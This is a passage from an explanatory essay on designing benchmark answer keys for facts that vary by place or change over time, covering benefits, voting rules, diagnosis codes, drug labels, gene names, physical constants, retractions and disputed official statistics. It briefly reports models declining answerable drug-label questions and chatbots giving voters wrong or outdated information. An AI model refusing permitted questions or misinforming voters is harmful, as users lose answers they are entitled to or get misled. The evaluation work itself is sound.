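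American benefit rules also vary by place. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) is federal, but states run it, ten of them through counties or districts. A family can qualify in one state but not in another. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the model evaluation company Vals AI, has 459 questions of the kind SNAP clients ask. Policy experts approved the marking criteria, about seven per question. Vals AI tested models on 230 of the questions, with and without web search, and with and without being able to ask a simulated client follow-up questions.

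| Model | Both | Follow-up questions | Web search | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.7% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 54.0% | 54.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 52.9% | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Average of all 13 models | 56.3% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 42.9% |

Search helped on average, though it made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse. Follow-up questions helped about as much, because the right answer often depends on who lives in the household or what they earn, and people leave those details out of their first question.

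Vals AI's score is the share of marking criteria that a model met, although the company describes the best result, 71.7%, as how often the model answered correctly. A reply that meets five of seven criteria scores 71%, and whether it would harm the client depends on which two it missed.

Grading errors also lower the scores. Vals AI compared its grader, Claude Opus 4.7, with human experts on about 120 criteria. The grader rejected 15 of the 82 that the experts had passed and accepted 7 that they had failed. At those rates, a flawless set of replies would score only about 82%, and Claude Fable 5's 71.7% would correspond to roughly 84% by the experts' standard. This correction is rough because the comparison was small and used replies from one other model. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because performance has "saturated", which the ceiling near 82% may partly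 explain. The results table does not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Models did worst on questions that depended on local office procedures, such as how to replace a lost payment card or reschedule a missed interview. Agencies often keep those procedures in internal manuals. Models also scored below average on the immigrant eligibility rules that Congress changed in July 2025, though only six questions covered citizenship and immigration.

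### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules present all the same difficulties, and voters cannot correct a mistake after election day. In a workshop at Columbia University in early 2024, participants rated more than half of the election answers from five models as inaccurate, according to PBS. Several groups ran larger tests before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the American democracy organisation States United, covers ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported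 that study for the broadcaster NPR on the eve of the vote, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the study's figures.

| Test | Date | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 8.2% (ChatGPT), 6.9% (Google) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, in English | June 2026 | 12% |
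| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | 13.9% |

The tests used different questions and different definitions of an error, so these figures don't show that chatbots improved and then got worse. By States United's second round, Google had begun to replace its written summaries with lists of links. All 79 replies from one of the three test set-ups were lists of links, which contain no claims that could be false. The second round also covered three states instead of six. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its replies about governors' races, but States United recorded those replies as incomplete, not inaccurate.

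De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rate they found should be higher than a national average. Before grading, they used state and local election websites and reports of new laws and lawsuits to write a full answer to each of 150 questions. Seven analysts sorted each reply into one of four main categories: complete and accurate, incomplete, outdated, or wrong for some other reason. In English, 71% of replies were complete and accurate, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were complete and accurate, mostly because the replies left out conditions or steps.

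GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate English replies to 89% of the questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 61% and 66%. The models had web search but did not always use it, and only about a third of the replies that cited no source were complete. Each model received each question once per language, so small differences between models mean little.

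In the October study, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, according to Bot Mutiny. In 5.9% of all answers, an error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Utah's rule on mail ballots shows why completeness is hard to grade. Voters have to write four identifying digits on the ballot, but officials will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine mentioned the signature check. The other 27 replies are incomplete only if the answer key treats the digits as essential, which the key's author has to decide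 before seeing any replies.

### How rules go out of date

When a legislature amends a rule, the old text remains the correct answer for the time before the amendment, whereas a revised growth rate is a better estimate for the same period as the original figure. The voting tests cover several ways a rule can change.

- **Amendment.** Minnesota used to require that the witness to an absentee ballot be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since a 2024 law, any US citizen aged 18 or over can do it. Models often gave the old rule in June 2026.
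- **Court ruling.** All six models said in at least one language that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot because of a missing or wrong date on the envelope. A 2025 court ruling had ended that, and a page that quotes only the statute would not show it.
- **Temporary law.** Arizona gives voters time after Election Day to confirm a signature that officials couldn't match. The usual limit in federal elections is five business days, but a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 election cycles. Five of the six models gave the old limit.

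A voter relying on the incorrect Arizona answer would have thought the deadline was Tuesday, November 10, 2026, instead of Sunday, November 8. Unless legislators act, the five-day limit should revert to business days in later elections, and the outdated answer will be correct again.

A law can also take effect long after it is published. Suppose a state enacts a new registration deadline in March that takes effect on 1 July. News stories in March will describe the new deadline, and a model that draws on them may give it to someone who asks in May, when the old one still applies. A grader that uses the newest text as the gold answer would make the same mistake.

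Official compilations also lag behind changes in the law. New US laws usually go into a supplement before editors add them to the main code, and a full new edition of the federal code appears every six years. A benchmark that copies its answers from the code can therefore be out of date when it is released. Case law has no single current text to consult, because overruled opinions stay in print unchanged.

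A gold answer about a rule therefore needs a good deal more than the answer itself. For the Arizona deadline, the record could look like this:

| What to record | Arizona example |
|---|---|
| Place | Arizona |
| Date the question refers to | General election of 3 November 2026 |
| Answer | Five calendar days after Election Day (8 November) |
| Legal source | House Bill 2785, which temporarily overrides the state code |
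| Period in force | 2024 to 2026 election cycles |
| Rule it replaced | Five business days (10 November) |
| Details a complete answer must include | The deadline applies to signatures that officials couldn't match |
| Date of last check | June 2026 |

Recording the rule that a law replaced lets a grader tell an outdated answer from an invented one, as archives of earlier releases do for job figures. Recording the period in force lets software retire the question when that period ends. The date of the last check matters because a court can suspend a rule at any time, so an answer checked in June may no longer hold when the test is rerun in October. When the answer is that no law exists, such as "Alaska has no law that allows this deduction", the record should also list the codes the researchers searched, since there is no provision to cite.

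Place can be the hardest entry in a record to fill in. For SNAP, it may have to be a county or even a single office, and the procedure may appear only in an unpublished agency manual. The record can then give only the date and the name of the expert who supplied the answer, so other researchers have no text to check the answer against.

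## Diagnosis codes, drug labels, gene names and physical constants

Reference tables are easier to test against than questions about benefits, because each entry has one value, set by an editor. The answer to a benefits question may run to several sentences and depend on the county. Hospitals, geneticists and physicists all use such tables, and the entries change for different reasons and at different speeds.

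### Diagnosis codes from memory

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases (ICD) gives every diagnosis a code. American hospitals record diagnoses and bill insurers with a more detailed US version, ICD-10-CM. Its codes have three to seven characters, and longer codes are generally more specific. A05.1, for example, is the code for botulism from food.

A diagnosis code that is wrong by one digit can mean a different disease, so only an exact match should count as correct. A05.0, one digit away from the code for botulism, is the code for food poisoning from staphylococcus bacteria. That illness usually passes within a day or so, while botulism can paralyse the muscles a patient needs to breathe. Such errors are easy to make. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) gives W61.69XD as the code for a follow-up visit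 by someone struck by a duck. The correct code is W61.62XD, and W61.69XD covers other kinds of contact with ducks.

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on the 27,320 different codes that appeared in a year of records at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. The models had to supply each code from its standard description, without search or tools. The codes came from ICD-10-CM, its predecessor ICD-9-CM, and CPT, a list of medical procedures that the American Medical Association owns and licenses. The table shows how often the models gave exactly the right code in December 2023.

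| Model | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

These percentages give rare and common codes equal weight. When the researchers drew 200 ICD-10-CM codes in proportion to their use in the hospitals, GPT-4 got 75.5% right. That result is closer to what a hospital would see, though GPT-4's lower, equal-weight score better measures how much of the table it had learned.

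Of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes, 18.5% did not exist and 12.7% were too vague for billing, but 68.8% were real codes that an insurer would accept, so software that only checks whether a code exists would not catch them. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 46 wrong codes and judged that five meant the same as the correct code, so exact matching was slightly too strict.

About 86% of GPT-4's wrong codes still had at least three correct characters in a row, so it often found the right group of diseases but not the right code within it. Soroush and colleagues found that the models did better on shorter codes and on codes common in the hospital's records. They also blame the way models split text into fragments, which ignores the structure of a code.

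### Models that can look up the code

Later models did not solve the problem by reasoning alone. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, a 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 gave the right code for the main diagnosis of 136 out of 300 hospital patients. Llama 3.1 got 128 right, GPT-4 got 122 and Gemini 1.5 got 44. These models had to work out the diagnosis as well as the code, so the scores are not comparable with those from Mount Sinai. The answer key is also imperfect, because the researchers converted the newer ICD-10 codes in the records to ICD-9, which American hospitals stopped using in 2015, and the two editions do not match one to one.

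Models do much better when they choose from a list. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested how well 33 models assigned codes to 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, using a classification for family doctors that has only several hundred codes. A search engine found likely candidates for each expression, and the model picked the best match. Twenty-eight models had an F-score above 0.8, and an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), reports a score of 0.89 for o3. Models with fewer than three billion parameters had trouble with input length and answer format.

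The steps can also run in the opposite order. In *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, a model reads the patient's record and describes each condition or procedure in words. Software then finds the entry in the official list whose description is closest in meaning. This system can't invent a code, but it can choose the wrong one. Mount Sinai has also added a look-up step, and the trade publication AJMC (2025) reported that the hospitals were piloting it in their records system for main diagnoses.

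Benchmarks can also use a look-up service to grade answers. *MedReaMM* (2026), a test of clinical diagnosis, lets models answer in ordinary words and uses the WHO's official coding service to convert each answer into a code from ICD-11, the latest edition. The score therefore measures whether the diagnosis is right, without requiring the model to produce the code itself. The researchers corrected the reference codes by hand, but only software codes the models' answers. If the service's main function finds no match, the grader uses a looser search, which could give an unusually worded diagnosis the wrong code.

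### A new edition every October

The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), issues a new edition of ICD-10-CM that takes effect each 1 October. Soroush and colleagues used the edition for October 2022 to September 2023. Each edition adds some codes and removes or splits others. The October 2021 edition, for example, split M54.5, the code for low back pain, into M54.50, M54.51 and M54.59, and insurers stopped accepting M54.5 for later visits.

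The right code therefore depends on the date of the visit. Years of billing guides and forum posts give M54.5, so a model may well keep repeating it. A gold answer needs to name the edition, but this is simpler than naming the vintage of a GDP figure, which later data might correct, because an edition's code stays correct for visits in that year.

The CDC also publishes the codes as a plain text file, with a code and a short description on each line. Software could compare two editions and list every entry that changed. Questions about only those entries would show how far a model's knowledge lags behind the official list.

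### US drug labels

Every prescription drug has a label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs to many pages and covers doses, side effects and warnings. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 17,223 questions on 700 of these labels, built with FDA staff who assess generic drugs. Of these questions, 9,888 require one section of a label, 3,400 require combining two sections, and 3,935 are about something the label does not mention, so the model should abstain.

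A language model wrote the questions. Three FDA reviewers rated 50 of them for relevance, and a GPT model applied the same instructions to the rest. The researchers then asked the questions with no label, with the whole label, and with only the passage that contained the answer. The table gives the share of correct answers to questions that need one section.

| Model | No label | Whole label | Right passage only |
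|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 36.9% | 56.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 54.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 54.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama 8B | 0.2% | 50.0% | 77.7% |

Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop between the last two columns to the difficulty of long documents, and scores were lower for longer labels. But the average label has only about 7,700 tokens (the fragments into which models split text), which is short for a current model. It is also odd that a small Llama model nearly matched GPT-5.2 in both columns. When very different models get nearly the same score, the test itself is often limiting their scores.

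The gold answer to each question comes from a single passage, but labels repeat facts in several sections. A model that reads the whole label may give a fuller answer from another section, and the researchers concede that the grader could mark it wrong. The grader, which is also a model, rejected some correct answers in a human check. People accepted 12 of 19 graded answers, but the grader had accepted only eight of those 12. It accepted none of the wrong answers. The sample is tiny, and the grader can't be rejecting a third of correct answers across the whole benchmark, because scores could not then be near 80%. Still, the true scores are probably higher than the published ones.

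Some of the missing points come from refusals. When given the whole label, GPT-5.2 declined 20.7% of the answerable single-section questions, and Claude Opus declined 11.1%. Models should have declined the questions that the label could not settle, but Claude Opus answered 22.6% of them. No other model answered more than 3.9%.

A drug label can also supply facts that ordinary text leaves out. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared how well different sources cover a drug's uses and its contraindications, the conditions that make it dangerous to take. The common antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for example, is dangerous for people with myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. For 574 drugs, Wikipedia articles named 20.3% of the sampled uses and 9.8% of the contraindications. Summaries of medical papers had a similar gap, while FDA labels covered both about equally. Because the researchers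 compared facts about the same drug, a drug's fame can't explain the difference.

The models they tested had the same gap. From the smallest to the largest of five Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), accuracy on uses rose by 18.3 points, but accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0. On five-option questions about who should avoid a drug, the larger models still scored close to random guessing. Using the FDA label to answer the safety questions raised accuracy by 15.8 points on questions whose answer the label stated. These models are small, and much larger ones probably know more. But with a gap like this, a benchmark that asks mainly what drugs are for would overstate how safe a model's advice is.

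The FDA revises labels and withdraws some of them. Xiong and colleagues released their questions as a frozen snapshot with the identifier of each label, so that a later version could track changes. Without that identifier, the correct answer to a question about "the label" could change, as it does for "the latest" unemployment rate.

### Gene names and locations

Genes have official names, and the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) keeps databases of their names, locations and functions. *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* presents GeneTuring, the best-known test built on this material. According to *GeneGenie*, the test had 600 questions when it appeared in 2023 and has since grown to 1,600, in 16 groups of 100. Some questions ask for the official name of a gene given an unofficial one. Others ask which chromosome holds a gene or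 a single-letter variation in DNA.

Access to the databases made a large difference. *GeneGPT*, a 2023 system that let a language model send requests to NCBI, averaged 0.83 out of 1 on GeneTuring tasks, compared with 0.44 for Microsoft's Bing chatbot with web search and 0.12 for ChatGPT. All of these systems are old, but in the later, larger test, the best of ten set-ups was again a model connected to NCBI, GPT-4o.

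Gene names change, so a correct answer can become outdated. In 2020, the committee that approves human gene names changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1, partly because spreadsheet programs kept turning the old names into dates. SEPT1 would have been the correct official name in a benchmark from 2019, and a model that learned mostly from the thousands of papers with the old names might still give it today. Databases list former names as synonyms, so a grader could easily record SEPT1 as outdated instead of invented.

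Questions about a gene's location avoid most of this trouble because they ask only for the chromosome. When scientists revise the reference map of the human genome, a gene's exact position shifts, but its chromosome rarely changes. The chromosome is also easier to guess than the exact position. About one gene in ten lies on chromosome 1, so a model that always gave that answer would score about 10%.

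### Physical constants and their stated uncertainty

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes recommended values for the physical constants, which an international committee, CODATA, works out from all available measurements every four years. The current set uses data up to the end of 2022 and was released on 20 May 2024, according to NIST. If the next set follows the same schedule, it will appear in the spring of 2028. A benchmark that copies the constants today would therefore stay current for more than a year, far longer than one that copies payroll figures.

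Some physical constants have no uncertainty. The Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, has been exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds since a 2019 reform of the International System of Units, because the metre, kilogram and second are now defined by fixed values. The speed of light has been exact for longer, at 299,792,458 metres per second. A grader needs to allow only for rounding when checking these constants.

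The gravitational constant G, which sets the strength of gravity, still depends on measurement. NIST's *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) gives it as 6.67430(15) × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. The digits in brackets are the standard uncertainty in the last two digits, so G is 6.67430 plus or minus 0.00015. This supplies a tolerance that nobody has to invent. A grader could accept any answer within two standard uncertainties:

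|a − v| ≤ 2u

Here a is the model's answer, v is the official value and u is its uncertainty. The rule needs one addition. Most textbooks give G as 6.67, which is 29 standard uncertainties from the official value but is a correct rounding of it. Adding r, half a unit in the last digit that the model gives, solves this:

|a − v| ≤ 2u + r

| Answer for G (× 10⁻¹¹) | 1% tolerance | 2u | 2u + r |
|---|---|---|---|
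| 6.67408 (official value in 2014) | accept | accept | accept |
| 6.67 | accept | reject | accept |
| 6.61 | accept | reject | reject |

A 1% tolerance is about 450 times as wide as the uncertainty, so it accepts 6.61, which no modern official table would support. The rounding rule rejects that value. The question should also specify a minimum number of digits, because otherwise a model could pass by answering 7.

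The published uncertainty of the gravitational constant, G, is partly a judgement, because laboratories that measure G disagree by more than their stated errors allow. Tiesinga, Mohr and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* that these inconsistencies remain. According to a document from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, the CODATA committee multiplied the uncertainties by 3.9 to reconcile the results. It kept the same value and uncertainty in 2022 because there were no new measurements. Without that factor, the tolerance would be about a quarter as wide.

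The 2019 reform also made several exact constants uncertain, including the magnetic permeability of the vacuum, which used to be exactly 4π × 10⁻⁷. NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants* (2025) now gives it as a measured value with an uncertainty of less than one part in a billion. The old exact value is within one standard uncertainty of the new one, but the official value from the 2018 set, 1.25663706212 × 10⁻⁶, is more than four away. A grader that used the current uncertainty would accept the figure from an old textbook and reject the one NIST recommended until 2024, so very precise questions need to name the edition they use, even in physics.

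### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A record's status can change while its text stays the same. When a journal retracts a paper for error or fraud, copies of the original remain online and in training data. The public Retraction Watch database lists retractions, so a tester can check any paper against it.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 widely discussed papers from such lists. In September 2024, they asked GPT-4o mini 30 times to assess the quality of each paper from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average score was between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". Only eight papers had first drawn serious criticism after the model's knowledge cutoff.

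Journals had retracted only 173 of the papers, and the others had corrections, warnings or critics. The researchers also never asked about retraction, so the model might have had this information but left it out of its answers.

In a later test, reported in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly whether each of 161 papers had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B correctly identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The prompt told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many responses said that the text gave no sign of a retraction. With different wording, the models might have identified more.

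The models rarely called a sound paper retracted, doing so in about 0.06% of answers when given titles and abstracts. Because retractions are rare, though, most of the papers a model calls retracted may still be sound. If journals had retracted 200 out of 100,000 papers, a model that recognised 18% of the retracted ones would correctly flag 36 papers and wrongly flag about 57.

A retraction does not prove that a paper's claims are false, since another study may have reached the same result. Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about 61 claims from retracted papers, and about two-thirds of the replies were at least partly positive. One claim was about the earliest known species of cheetah, whose only fossil was a forgery, and the journal had retracted that paper in 2012. Few of the other claims could be marked true or false so clearly. Whether a journal has retracted a paper has a definite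 answer on any given date, but whether a claim is true often doesn't.

Training data often include retracted papers without noting the retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145 of these papers, the collection did not mention the retraction for 79%. Gracia, who co-founded a company that sells tools in this area, relied on an AI model for nearly all the checking.

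A related experiment by Gracia suggests a remedy. Gracia showed five models the original and the officially corrected version of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which applied. The models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about chance level. When each version had its date and a label identifying the correction, they chose it 93% of the time, and the four larger models almost always did. The label nearly gives the answer away, but a plain copy of a text lacks this information.

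Web search doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find a paper's retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools made specifically for research did this for none of the papers. Newer versions have since replaced most of these products.

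*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score equal to 1 minus the share of supporting citations that point to retracted papers without a warning. Because so few papers are retracted, a system that ignored retractions would often still score about 0.998 overall. The score becomes useful only on disputed subjects, where retracted papers are concentrated.

### The best answer key

ICD-10-CM makes the best answer key of these tables. Its editor cannot be wrong about what a code means, because the list defines it. The same is true of official gene names and the exact constants, but not of the gravitational constant G, a drug label or a scientific paper, which describe things that later evidence can contradict. Each ICD-10-CM edition also has a start and an end date. There are more than 70,000 codes, most of them so obscure that they probably appear rarely in a model's training data.

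NIST's table is better documented, since it gives the uncertainty of every measured value. But it has only a few hundred constants, and textbooks often repeat the important ones, so a high score on them would be weak evidence of what else a model knows. Drug labels matter more to patients than either table, but a benchmark has to turn their prose into questions and grade free-form replies, and both steps added errors in *FDARxBench*.

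The main drawback of ICD-10-CM as a benchmark is that nobody needs a model to recall codes, because software can look them up. A more useful test would give the model a patient's notes, the date of the visit and the official list, and ask for the code. Only a trained person could grade the answer, because the list defines each code but doesn't show which one fits the patient.

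## When a model's answer and the official figure disagree

A death count, an inflation rate or a health agency's advice, unlike a list of diagnosis codes, describes something outside the agency that publishes it, so the agency can get it wrong. Marking a model's answer wrong because it differs from the official one assumes that the official answer is correct and current and answers the same question. A mismatch has at least five possible explanations.

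| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong | 0.8% for French growth in 2024, when the IMF's figure was 1.1% |
| The model gives another vintage or definition | 4.7 million for India's recorded COVID-19 deaths, which is an estimate of excess deaths |
| Two official bodies differ | The CDC and the WHO on whether vaccines cause autism |
| No official figure exists | Any number for the US consumer price index in October 2025 |
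| The official source is wrong or disputed | 25.6% for Argentine inflation in 2012, when the official rate was 10.8% |

A single mismatch can have more than one explanation. For example, India's death count and the WHO's estimate measure different things, and India also says the estimate is wrong.

### Telling the explanations apart

A benchmark builder can check the explanations in order, starting with the cheapest:

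1. Open the official source again. If the gold answer contains a copying error, or the agency has revised the figure, correct the key and regrade every model.
2. Check whether the agency published a figure for that period at all. If it didn't, the right reply is that there is none.
3. Compare the model's answer with earlier versions of the figure. A match means that the answer is out of date.
4. Compare it with related figures, such as those for another unit, area, period or definition. If one matches, reread the question. A question that allows both readings is faulty, while a precise one means that the model chose the wrong figure.
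5. Look up what other official bodies report for the same quantity.
6. Look for evidence against the official figure itself, such as a warning from the agency, a formal finding by another body, or independent measurements that agree with each other and not with the agency.
7. If nothing explains the answer, record it as an error.

The third, fourth and fifth checks can produce matches by chance. Suppose a growth rate could plausibly be anything from 0.0% to 3.0%, which makes 31 possible answers to one decimal place, and the builder compares the model's answer with six alternative figures. A random guess would match one of them about 19% of the time, so a single match is weak evidence of where an answer came from. If a model's answers match the same alternative series for ten quarters in a row, chance is no longer a serious explanation.

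The sixth check should also cover some questions where the model and the key agree. A model that repeats a false official figure is marked correct, so a builder who investigates only the mismatches will never find the error. The corrected score for STARA, the system that searches legal codes, had the same weakness.

### The missing price index for October 2025

The US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, which left October without an unemployment rate, also stopped BLS from collecting that month's shop prices. BLS could not collect them later, so it published no all-items consumer price index for October and no monthly change for October or November. A few component indexes exist for October because BLS gets their data from other sources.

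A model could easily invent a plausible figure for October, such as 324.5, because the index was 324.800 in September and 324.122 in November. If a benchmark's software had filled in the missing October value by interpolation, its grader would accept that number.

There is even a government figure for the month. The US Treasury needs an index for every month to calculate payments on its inflation-linked bonds. When one is missing, its rules extend the last published index at the average monthly rate of the previous twelve months. September 2024's index was 315.301, so the substitute for October 2025 is:

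324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) ≈ 325.604

This number is used to calculate bond payments, but it does not measure prices, and it is higher than the index for the months before and after. A model that reports it as the consumer price index is wrong, while one that explains what the number is gives a better answer than the answer key.

If BLS published no index for a month, a grader also needs to count a reply that says so as correct and "I don't know" as an abstention. A prompt that always requires a number, like the one in the Federal Reserve's test, would prevent the model from giving the correct answer.

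### COVID-19 deaths in India

By the end of 2021, India's government had recorded about 481,000 deaths from COVID-19. On 5 May 2022, the WHO estimated that the country had about 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly ten times the government's count. The WHO's range ran from about 3.3 million to 6.5 million.

The official count covers deaths that the authorities attributed to the disease. Excess deaths are the difference between all deaths, from any cause, and the number that would have been expected without the pandemic:

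excess deaths = actual deaths − expected deaths

Excess mortality includes people who died without being tested and people who died of something else because hospitals were full. It also falls if a lockdown prevents other deaths, such as those on the roads. Even a perfect count of COVID-19 deaths would therefore differ from it.

India's health ministry rejected the estimate on the day the WHO published it. The ministry objected that the WHO had used a mathematical model when India had its own death registrations, and had taken figures for 17 states from websites and media reports. The objection to modelling has some force, because the WHO's range is wide.

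But India's own registrations also point to far more deaths than the official count. The country registered about 7.6 million deaths in 2019, 8.1 million in 2020 and 10.2 million in 2021. If 2019 is the expected level, the excess over the next two years is about 3.1 million. Better registration probably explains some of the rise, and population growth alone would have added some deaths, but registers also miss deaths that families never report. This rough estimate uses none of the WHO's modelling and is still more than six times the official count.

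Both 481,000 and 4.7 million can be correct answers, depending on the question. The first answers "How many COVID-19 deaths had India's government recorded by 31 December 2021?" The second is closer to answering "How many people died in India because of the pandemic?", though a good reply would also give the estimate's range and mention that India disputes it. Most people would ask "How many people in India died of COVID-19?", which neither figure answers exactly.

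### Argentina's inflation from 2007 to 2015

In early 2007, Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics office. For years afterwards, INDEC reported inflation of around 10% a year while private economists estimated 20% or more. In 2011, the government fined consultancies that published higher figures. Opposition members of Congress then began publishing an average of the private estimates. For 2012, that average was 25.6%, compared with INDEC's 10.8%.

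Private estimates could be wrong too, so the most useful evidence is a comparison across countries. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected online prices from the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation calculated from those prices was close to the official rate. In Argentina it was nearly three times the official rate. Because the method worked in the other four countries, the most likely explanation for the gap is that INDEC's figures were false.

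The IMF censured Argentina on 1 February 2013 for failing to correct its inflation and GDP data, and lifted the censure in November 2016. In between, the IMF kept publishing the official figures in the *World Economic Outlook*, with a footnote about the censure. Software that copied the table without the footnote would have collected reference answers that the IMF had warned readers about.

A new government declared a statistical emergency in early 2016, and INDEC now tells users to treat its figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations. That warning does not provide more accurate figures. The error is also too large for any tolerance to cover. At 10% a year, prices rise 2.4-fold in nine years, and at 25% they rise 7.5-fold.

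### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Argentina's case took years to settle, but hardly anyone disagrees about it now. The CDC's case is still open for benchmark purposes, because the agency stands by its new position.

On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced the text of *Autism and Vaccines*, a web page for the public that had summarized studies finding no link under the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism". The CDC now says that this heading is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies have not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, and that health authorities have ignored studies that support one.

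The CDC's revised page on autism and vaccines still has its old heading, now with an asterisk. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, by FactCheck.org, explains that the CDC kept the heading because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. Cassidy had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary in return for promises that included leaving such statements up. Two benchmark builders could therefore copy opposite gold answers from the page on the same day, one from the heading and one from the text below it.

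According to KFF Health News, Kennedy personally ordered the change, and the CDC's specialists in developmental disability had no say in it. Andrew Nixon, the health department's communications director, defended the new text, telling CBS News that studies had not definitively ruled out an association and that agencies had dismissed research on possible biological mechanisms. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Kennedy called the idea that testing had settled the matter "just a lie".

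The argument about ruling things out sets a standard that no evidence could meet. A study can show that any effect is smaller than a certain size, and bigger studies can lower that limit, but none can lower it to zero. The CDC could never say that anything is safe under this standard.

The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and none of them supports a link between vaccines and autism. The CDC now cites a 2014 study that compared national trends in autism with trends in the aluminium content of vaccines. A Danish study from July 2025 used individual records of more than 1.2 million children and found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The CDC took two of that study's supplementary results as signs of a possible risk. But the researchers had made more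 than 540 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 27 would look significant by chance.

The department is right only in saying that researchers have not tested each of the seven vaccines given in the first year of life separately for a link with autism, although most have been part of some study. This gap in the detail of the evidence gives no reason to think that a link exists.

Other official bodies have not followed the CDC. A WHO expert committee that met on 27 November 2025, eight days after the change, reviewed 31 studies from 2010 to August 2025 and again found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The committee had reached the same conclusion several times between 2002 and 2012, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). *Pediatricians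 and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians in the United States no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine information, and some write their own.

None of this makes everything from the CDC unreliable. The agency also publishes ICD-10-CM, and nobody disputes its list of codes. Evaluators have to judge each table or page used as an answer key separately, and when one changes, it helps to ask whether the change came with new data and a stated method.

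### How chatbots answered after the change

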